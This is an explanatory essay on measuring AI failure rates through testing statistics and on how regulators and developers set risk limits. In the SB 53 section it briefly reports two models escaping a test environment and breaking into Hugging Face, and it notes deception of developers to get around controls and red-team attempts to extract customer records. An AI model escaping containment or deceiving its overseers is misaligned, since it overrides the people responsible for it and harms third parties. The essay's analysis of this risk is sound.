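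In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier weighs an argument for driverless cars against an objection that draws on drug trials, and finds both compelling. They conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different decisions. The cars' overall record is good evidence on whether a city should allow them at all, but whether they should be near school buses this term depends on how they behave there. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what should make a company stand down when there is proof that its software is breaking road rules. One answer would be for the company and the school district to agree, before the term starts, on a failure budget, meaning a maximum number of illegal passes per thousand encounters with school buses.

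## How much testing does it take to support each figure?

A failure budget is of little use unless someone can check whether the system stays within it. A week of logs may be enough for common failures, but the company may see no rare ones, and it then has to work out how much it can conclude from a clean record.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the support agent discloses records with probability p per conversation, and the company tests it on n independent conversations. The probability that none of them ends in a disclosure is

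(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were large, a clean test would be a remarkable piece of luck. At 95% confidence, the company rules out every rate at which a clean test would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate it can't rule out is the one at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05. For any confidence level c, that gives

upper bound = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

Srivastava calculates that, at 95% confidence, it takes 29 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 0.1, 299 to show that it is below 0.01, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.001. The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the limit. To show that disclosures occur in fewer than one conversation per million, the company therefore needs about three million conversations without one, or two and a half years of traffic.

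An agent that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires three million conversations without a disclosure. To have an even chance of passing, it would need a true disclosure rate of about one in 4.3 million, and for a 95% chance, about one in 58 million. The company could plan a longer test that allows for some disclosures, with about 4.7 million conversations to allow for one or 6.3 million to allow for two.

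The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every disclosure. Human raters and AI judges both make mistakes. If they caught only half of the disclosures, the company would need six million clean conversations instead of three million.

### What a clean test leaves out of the average

The same rare failures also make expected severity hard to estimate, but in a different way. In a typical month, which has no disclosure, the average severity in the logs is about $0.06 per conversation, a quarter below the true $0.08. In a month with one disclosure, the average is about $0.26. The monthly figure will therefore hardly ever be close to the true one.

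The estimate of the average cost per conversation improves slowly as the company collects more data. The cost of a conversation has a standard deviation of about $20, and disclosures account for 99% of the variance. The company would need about 6.3 million conversations to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true average.

The rate of failures costing $200 or more is much easier to estimate. A typical month has ten of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 18 per 100,000 conversations. However, nearly all of those failures are unauthorised refunds, so the estimate provides little evidence about disclosures.

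After a month without a disclosure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the disclosure rate is below 30 per million conversations. This limit is valid, though it is thirty times the true rate. To get a similar limit for expected severity, the company has to multiply 30 per million by the cost of a disclosure, which it has never seen. Unless somebody can cap that cost, no number of conversations without a disclosure can set an upper limit on expected severity. The limit would be $0.60 per conversation if a disclosure cost $20,000, which is ten times the cost per conversation of all the failures in the logs, and $600 if a disclosure cost $20 million.

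### Testing to find faults and testing to estimate a rate

All of this applies only to tests that resemble ordinary use, and many tests of AI systems deliberately don't. Zhao separates debug testing, which looks for failures so that developers can fix their causes, from acceptance testing, which treats the system as if it were already in service and estimates the risk that remains. Zhao compares debug testing to a driving instructor, who makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go wrong, and acceptance testing to an examiner, who follows a set protocol meant to resemble everyday driving.

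Suppose a red team, whose job is to attack the agent and expose its weaknesses, writes 1,000 messages designed to extract other people's records, and 20 of them succeed. The agent's disclosure rate depends on both this 2% success rate and how often real conversations contain such messages. The attacks would cause one disclosure per million conversations if one conversation in 20,000 contained such a message, and 100 per million if one in 200 did. The red team's results don't show which is closer to the truth. Even if all 1,000 attacks had failed, the company couldn't use the zero-failure formula to put an upper limit on the agent's disclosure rate, because real attackers can try other attacks.

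Difficult benchmarks have a similar problem. Zhao places them closer to debug testing, because people choose the tasks to expose weaknesses rather than to match what any particular group of users asks for. A system that scores 60% on hard billing disputes could still have a very low failure rate in a service where such disputes are rare.

Representative tests, however, find faults slowly. In 299 ordinary conversations, the support agent would leave about six requests unresolved and have only a 28% chance of doing anything worse. A red team might take only an afternoon to find a way to extract records, and the company should fix that fault without waiting to learn how often customers would trigger it.

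Zhao uses probabilities because assessors don't know which requests trigger a failure or which will arrive. That uncertainty remains even if software fails systematically, as Khlaaf objects.

### One model, several failure rates

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, uses an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs to show how much measured accuracy depends on the choice of test cases. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%. A tester who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Both testers could have arrived at that figure by weighting their results to match that ratio.

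Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do this for language models with a method called HIP-LLM. It divides a model's work into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into narrower kinds of task. It weights the results by how often each kind occurs to estimate the probability that the model completes a given number of future tasks without failure. GPT-4o's uneven reading scores, mentioned earlier, come from this work. It scored 90.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice questions at high-school level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same tests. The researchers tried three mixes of these two kinds of task, which give the following weighted averages.

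| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

GPT-4o would be slightly better for a user whose questions were nearly all like BoolQ's, but Sonnet is ahead once RACE-H questions make up more than about 3% of the mix. Testing either model on a million more questions in the wrong proportions would make its score more precise, but the score would still be wrong for the user's actual mix.

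The figures illustrate the method and shouldn't count as evidence about the models. The paper's table ranks GPT-4o last of four models on RACE-H, but its description of the corresponding graph ranks GPT-4o second. The mixes of requests are also invented. For a real service, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest collecting logs, counting the requests in each category and updating the counts from time to time. That should work well for billing questions, but it will work less well for the unusual requests that lead the agent to open the wrong customer's account, since the logs may contain only a handful of them. If the company underestimates the share of such requests by half, it will also underestimate the resulting disclosures by half.

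### When many tests count as few

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so testers sometimes run one prompt repeatedly. A prompt that produces a bad answer 1% of the time has a 3% chance of doing so in three runs, but a 63% chance in a hundred. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran about 90 prompts from a safety benchmark through four models, three times each and then a hundred times each. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower with a hundred runs. Failures occurred even when temperature, the setting that controls how much the output varies, was zero.

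Broadwater then forecast incidents by multiplying the failure rates by a number of requests, and the comparison between models depended heavily on what counted as an incident. Counting only harmful replies, the forecast per 100,000 requests was 5,361 for Google's small model Gemma 3N and 1,262 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Including replies that should have been refusals raised these to 19,504 and 1,715. Including gibberish as well left Gemma's figure unchanged but raised GPT-OSS's to 7,821. Gemma's forecast is therefore about 4, 11 or 2.5 times GPT-OSS's, depending on the definition. The forecasts also assume that every request resembles the benchmark's prompts, which all concern safety and security risks, but few customers of a support agent would send such prompts.

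Running one prompt repeatedly provides good evidence about that prompt but little about any other. Suppose one customer account in 10,000 has a data flaw that makes the agent disclose somebody else's records in 1% of conversations about that account. If every account is equally likely to come up, the agent discloses records in one conversation in a million overall. The company tests 1,000 randomly chosen accounts with 3,000 conversations about each, or three million in total. There is still a 90% chance that none of those accounts has the flaw, in which case no conversation will disclose anyone else's records.

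Real conversations can also depend on one another. In an earlier example, disclosures happened only when the search index broke, and each break exposed records in ten conversations. If the overall rate is one in a million, breaks occur once in ten million conversations. Three million conversations would then have a 74% chance of being clean, instead of the 5% expected if conversations were independent, so an agent right at the limit would usually pass the test. The company would need about 30 million clean conversations for 95% confidence.

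Zhao would have testers detect such links by recording where each conversation starts and ends, what the system resets in between, and which users, incidents and retrieved documents the conversations share. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues studied one kind of dependence by asking a model 300 BoolQ questions in a single session, keeping all the earlier questions and answers in its context. They raised the assumed accuracy on BoolQ from 91.5% to 94% and 94.5% to represent the effect of memory, and the reliability estimates shifted smoothly. But raising the accuracy only changes the average. It doesn't show how much less information linked conversations provide, which is what would mislead the company here.

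### Testing where failures are likely

Most companies cannot test three million conversations, so researchers have looked for ways to test fewer. One way is to test the inputs most likely to fail more often than customers send them, then weight the results to correct for the difference. If a kind of request appears ten times as often in the tests as in ordinary use, each failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. This gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use, provided the tests can include every kind of input that might fail.

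In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied this to nine templates for school-level maths problems, varying the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. Failures were heavily concentrated. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of GPT-OSS 20B's failures came when a certain fraction was 2/7. In another about mixing sugar and water, 86% of a Qwen maths model's failures came when the water part of the ratio was 1, because the model needlessly converted cups to teaspoons.

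Kim and colleagues' procedure starts with random versions of a problem and records which names and numbers appear in the failures. It then makes those values more likely in the next round, and repeats this ten times. The largest reported reduction in testing was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. The reduction was no more than a factor of about 17 for any other combination of model and template, and some showed almost none. For the largest reduction, a failure meant that the majority of 16 answers to the same question was wrong. With four answers instead of 16, the reduction on the same template nearly disappeared. Majority voting removes random errors and leaves the systematic ones, which the procedure can learn to find. The researchers expect the method to be less effective when a model answers only once, as a support agent normally does.

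For the support agent, suppose all disclosures involve the 1% of conversations with customers who share a name with someone else. About 30,000 clean tests on those customers, a hundredth of the original three million, would put their disclosure rate below one in 10,000, or at most one disclosure per million conversations overall. But if the agent can also disclose records in the other 99% of conversations, those tests would not reveal it. Kim and colleagues guard against this by drawing between 10% and 50% of their final sample from the ordinary mix. However, an extra 3,000 ordinary conversations without a disclosure would only show that the rate there is below about one in 1,000.

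The procedure also needs some examples of failure, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template that produced too few. The paper's title refers to "five nines", which implies a failure rate of 0.001%, but the rates they estimated were mostly at least ten times higher, at 0.01% or more. These results don't yet justify assuming the same reduction in testing at a failure rate of one in a million.

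### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that a test is too small to reveal. They measure the probability that each query will cause the unwanted behaviour, rather than recording whether it did. A query that is refused almost every time may still have a one in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer. The highest probability is likely to be greater in a larger set of queries, and Jones and colleagues found that it grows with the size of the set in a fairly regular way.

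The logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of one in 10,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 1,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a quarter. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about one in 180, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 49. The researchers fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

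Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings for forecasting the riskiest misuse query, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a company that needs to know whether its system will disclose records once or ten times in a million conversations.

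Jones and colleagues follow a single behaviour throughout, so their approach has a better foundation than Wang's failed attempt to predict severe errors from mild ones. It still depends on the pattern continuing beyond the data, and the ten highest probabilities can vary a good deal from one test set to another. The largest extrapolation they checked was about a thousandfold. They also assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same source. That assumption would fail if attackers adapted to the agent's defences or if customers started using the agent for something new.

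### Counting evidence from before the test

A company may have reasons to trust its agent before testing begins, such as a design that restricts which records the agent can open. Bayesian methods combine these reasons with the test results. An ordinary Bayesian assessment requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could justify all of those probabilities. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that the conservative version requires only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and then uses the most pessimistic set of probabilities consistent with them.

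Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe the basic case. Engineers have a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a demanding goal ε, and they need to show that it is no higher than a looser limit b. The worst case is that the rate is either exactly ε or just above b. After n clean and independent tests, the confidence that the limit holds is at least

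θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose the limit is one disclosure per million conversations and the goal is one per ten million. Engineers who start out 80% sure that the system meets the goal need about 1.7 million conversations without a disclosure to be 95% sure that it is within the limit. Those who start out 90% sure need about 830,000, and those who start out only 50% sure need about 3.3 million, more than the ordinary calculation requires. The savings come entirely from the initial confidence, so an engineer who was 90% sure for bad reasons would stop testing far too early.

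Salako and Zhao also find that when engineers doubt that the tests are independent, clean results can eventually make them less confident. In an invented example, the engineers are 80% sure that the failure rate is one in ten million. They give a 15% chance to a rate just above the limit and a 5% chance to failures that come in long, rare clusters, in which case they would expect a clean run however bad the agent is. After three million clean conversations, their confidence that the agent meets the limit has risen from 80% to 91%. After ten million, it has fallen to 85%, because even a very good agent might have failed once in that many conversations, while a clean record is still what they would expect if failures were clustered. These engineers can never reach 95% by counting clean conversations. They would have to look for the clusters directly, for instance by breaking the search index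 on purpose.

A company might care less about the failure rate than about the chance of getting through the next year without a disclosure. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) derives worst-case values for such probabilities.

### When the evidence expires

Even a sound test applies only to the system the company tested. Three million conversations would take two and a half years, and few companies will leave a language model, its instructions and its documents unchanged for that long. Live traffic alone therefore probably can't support the claim. Simulated customers could supply the conversations faster, but the company would have to show that they behave like real customers.

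Some old evidence can still be useful after a change to the system. Srivastava proposes a register that lists which parts of the system each piece of evidence depends on, and how strongly. The size of a change then determines what happens to the evidence.

| Dependence on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
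| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

If the company switched to a new model, its tests for disclosures would become invalid. Tests of whether staff catch bad refunds during the payment hold depend less on the model, so the company might classify them as relevant and repeat them by a set deadline. Nobody has validated the table's suggested defaults, and they don't cover the gradual effect of many small patches. Srivastava advises companies to set a limit on such patches as well.

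A change in how customers use the agent can require less testing than a change in the agent itself. If billing questions rise from a tenth of conversations to a fifth, the company can reweight its existing results, as long as it recorded them by type of request and tested each type enough. Reweighting doesn't work for a type of request that nobody sent before.

Some confidence may also carry over from one version to the next. Salako and Zhao describe earlier work that carries it over when there is evidence that the new system is no worse than the old one. That evidence is hard to get for a retrained language model. The company could confirm within a month or two that unauthorised refunds had not become more common, but it would again need millions of conversations to confirm the same for disclosures.

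## Which measure decides whether a system may be used?

The support company can choose its own failure budget and decide how much testing is enough. Regulators have a large say in those decisions for aircraft and reactors, and lawmakers have begun to influence them for AI. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 use both probability and severity, but neither sets a maximum failure rate.

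### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but in practice the Act mostly sorts systems by what people use them for. It bans some uses, puts others in a "high-risk" class with many duties, and places few or no duties on the rest. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer-service chatbots in this last group. The support agent would probably stay there no matter how often it disclosed records, although data-protection law would still apply to each leak.

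Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must judge that both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk of the system are acceptable. These correspond roughly to a score for each failure mode and a figure for the whole system, but the Act doesn't give a number for either.

The duty to report accidents works differently, because it starts at a severity threshold. Article 3 counts an incident as serious if it leads to any of these:

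- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Probability is irrelevant because the harm has already happened. If the support agent were a high-risk system, a single disclosure of records in a million conversations would probably count as a breach of rights, whatever it cost, but ten unauthorised refunds a month would not.

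The European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or involves widespread lawbreaking across several countries. A power failure has a shorter deadline than a death, so the deadlines seem to reflect how far harm could spread as well as how severe it is.

Most of this is not yet in force. Amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the definitions of risk and serious incident. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)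 attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The EU AI Act's *Article 73*, on a website that tracks the law, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty. But that duty covers only high-risk systems, so it may have little effect before the postponed rules apply.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It covers only developers of very large models, trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill's text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if,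 in that incident, the model also helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

The law sets a precise severity threshold, but its only standard for likelihood is that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A developer who estimates the chance of such an incident at one in 10,000 can't tell from the law whether that is material. The severity threshold was also a choice, since a draft quoted by the California State Assembly set it at more than 100 people.

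The losses must also come from a "single incident." At $20,000 per customer, the support agent would have to disclose more than 50,000 customers' records at once to pass $1 billion. The same losses spread over years of separate leaks would not count.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most incidents on the law's list count only if somebody has already been hurt. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

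In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the event fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The company, which had once opposed the law, then asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The second change would move the threshold from injury to behaviour that could lead to injury, so regulators would hear about near misses.

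SB 53 lets developers choose their own safeguards. Large developers, with revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework that includes their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and then comply with it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report co-written by Ziosi, defends this as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to rules that may not work. California has since added a system of independent AI audits through AB 1405 and SB 813, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company has followed its framework, but if the framework sets no tolerable level of risk, the auditor has nothing to compare a risk estimate with.

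### Frequency-number curves

Hazardous industries have levels of acceptable risk. Engineers often draw a site's risk as a frequency-number (F-N) curve, an exceedance curve with the number of deaths on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of accidents at least that deadly on the vertical axis. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the site's curve has to stay below it.

One well-known point comes from HSE, which treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable at a major industrial site if it is likelier than one in 5,000 a year. If each such accident killed exactly 50, the limit would allow

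50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01 expected deaths a year

The limit for 500 deaths depends on how steeply the line falls. If the number of deaths multiplied by the yearly probability stays at 0.01, the limit is one in 50,000 a year. For many years the Netherlands used a steeper guideline, one in 100,000 a year for ten or more deaths and one in 10 million for a hundred or more, so ten times as many deaths meant a limit a hundred times as strict. Applied to the British starting point, that slope would put the limit for 500 deaths at one in 500,000 a year, or 0.001 expected deaths a year.

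One reason for a steeper line is that one accident with 500 deaths may do more damage than ten accidents with 50 each. It can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a community and end public support for an industry. Another reason is that estimates for the largest accidents are the least reliable, so a stricter limit leaves room for error.

There is also a mathematical reason. The area under an F-N curve is the expected number of deaths a year. Along the gentler line, accidents with 50 to 500 deaths add about 0.023 expected deaths a year, as do accidents with 500 to 5,000 deaths and every further tenfold range, so the total keeps growing for as long as larger accidents are possible. Along the steeper line, accidents with 50 to 500 deaths add about 0.018, and each further tenfold range adds a tenth as much as the one before, so the total levels off at about 0.02.

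The objection is that every death matters equally. A company that spends its safety budget on the steep end of the curve may prevent one improbable disaster but neglect many small accidents, even if preventing those would save more lives. Someone who accepts this objection would judge the site by its expected number of deaths and wouldn't need the curve.

### A reliability engineer's comparison

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in December 2025, examines how far AI is from such limits. Its author used to assess risks at ExxonMobil. MIRI argues that nobody should build superintelligent AI for now. The essay is part of a series that presents only its authors' views, but this author also thinks AI is extremely likely to cause human extinction.

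The essay puts the highest risk routinely accepted from one source in oil and gas at very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death a year, which is about an average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts much more, a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a single mission, and the actual failure rate of crewed launches has been closer to 1%. Twenty missions exactly at NASA's limit would have about a 7% chance of losing at least one crew. Everyone involved in these missions knows the danger and has decided the work is worth it, which isn't true of people who live near a refinery. For accidents that could kill people in nearby cities, the essay describes an extended risk matrix with stricter limits, and says mature industries don't start an operation unless they can establish that it meets those limits.

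The author then puts AI on the matrix, with extinction as the worst credible outcome and a probability of 5% to 10%, the median answers in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The author compares this with the limit set by the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the atomic bomb and had decided to leave the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. A 5% risk is about 17,000 times that limit. The author roughly estimates that even an international ban on superintelligence and a huge investment in alignment research wouldn't bring the risk down to Compton's limit.

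The industrial figures are useful regardless of one's view of MIRI, but AI's position on the matrix rests on opinion. The survey recorded what researchers believed, whereas Compton's colleagues understood the physics well enough to calculate whether the atmosphere would burn. The author also points out that the 5% covers a whole field over an unstated period, while industrial limits apply to one site for one year, and that the comparison ignores the benefits of AI. These differences are large, but many more would be needed to close a gap of 17,000.

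F-N curves don't help much at the scale of human extinction. If the less steep British line continued to eight billion deaths, it would allow extinction about once in 800 billion years. No test or argument could show that a technology meets such a limit.

### What developers promise

AI companies set limits mainly by capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It names abilities that could lead to such harm, such as skill at cyberattacks, and requires stronger safeguards once a model has them, but it doesn't limit the probability of the harm itself. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and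 work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A support company that worked this way would require an output filter on an agent that could open any customer's account, whether the agent disclosed records once in a thousand conversations or once in a million.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act, takes a similar approach. Developers who sign it define tiers for each systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control. The tiers have to refer to capabilities and may also use estimates of risk. Touzet and colleagues note that the code calls for risk modelling too. Signatories estimate both probability and severity, but they may express them in words, and the code sets no maximum for either. (The providers of these models also have a separate duty under the AI Act to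 report serious incidents, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* points out.)

The table compares the severity thresholds and the limits on likelihood.

| Source of the limit | What counts as severe | Limit on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, per mission | Loss of the crew | 1 in 270 |
| HSE, per industrial site | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | One death, or another listed harm | None, since the duty begins after the harm |
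| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Sufficiently minimize" |

The last phrase comes from OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, refers to "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", much like SB 53. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework. The engineer in MIRI's series knew of no major AI company that had published an estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards.

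### Should there be a number?

Without a numerical estimate of risk, it is hard to say when safeguards are good enough. Ziosi and colleagues observe that crossing a capability threshold shows that harm is possible, but the threshold leaves out much of what determines how likely the harm is, such as who is trying to cause it. Developers then have trouble justifying one level of protection over another. Touzet and colleagues say that companies treat capability scores as the output of a risk model, when the scores are more like an input. In one arrangement they describe, developers would estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, independent experts would audit the estimates, and regulators would compare them with a limit set in advance.

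A fixed limit would also prevent risk from rising gradually across releases. Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers now assess marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds compared with some baseline, often an earlier model or a competitor's. If each release may be 10% riskier than the last, the risk could be 2.6 times as high after ten releases, even though each increase looked small.

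However, nobody has the data to check a small probability. Three million conversations without a disclosure would support a limit of one per million, but no equivalent test exists for a cyberattack that has never happened. A developer could choose assumptions that bring its estimate just under the limit. The engineer in MIRI's series says that even oil companies often use motivated reasoning to keep a risk out of the zone that would force a shutdown. Some harms, such as discrimination, may not fit a probability and a severity. Somebody also has to choose the limit, which Touzet and colleagues regard as a political decision and leave to policymakers.

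These objections are stronger against treating an estimate as proof of safety than against publishing one. If a company says that a catastrophe has a one in 10,000 chance each year, outsiders can attack its assumptions and ask why that risk is acceptable. A promise to minimise risk sufficiently is much harder to challenge. Companies also can't cite a lack of data as a reason not to publish estimates for failures that happen every week, such as unauthorised refunds.

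### A hard limit with cost weighing below it

Some industries use both measures, one after the other. Ziosi and colleagues report that in UK nuclear power, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Under British law, this generally means they must take a safety precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

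The support company could do the same for disclosures, with a ceiling of two per million conversations and a floor of one per 10 million. The second agent, at three per million, would exceed the ceiling and could not be used. The first, at one per million, would fall between the two limits. An output filter that halved the first agent's disclosures would prevent 0.6 a year, worth $12,000. The company would have to buy the filter at $10,000 a year and probably at $15,000, but would not have to at $500,000. It would use the severe-failure rate to decide whether the agent may run, and then expected severity to decide how much more to spend on it. RADE's capped probabilities follow the same order.

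According to MIRI's series, oil companies make a similar division. They first bring high safety risks down to an acceptable level, then look for the best return on money spent to prevent financial losses. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly under deep uncertainty and for harms that have no price. This is a reason to apply the ceiling to such harms instead of weighing them against benefits.

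The AI Act puts this structure into law. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2025) describes how the Act bans unacceptable risks outright and scales duties to the risk below that level. Even a ban may require judging likelihood. The 2026 amendments prohibit systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. If a system wasn't built for that purpose, the ban applies when such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards can be adequate if they sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such images, but lawmakers again gave no figure.

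A ceiling can also be a guarantee instead of a rate. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the rest. They doubt that today's AI models can offer such guarantees, because developers train them instead of designing their inner workings, and they call for research into models that engineers can prove safe. Until such models exist, a company can get some guarantees from the software around the model. If the database releases only the records of the customer who has logged in, the support agent can't retrieve anyone else's from it, however badly the model behaves. The company would still have to check that the database enforces the rule and that records don't reach the agent some other way.
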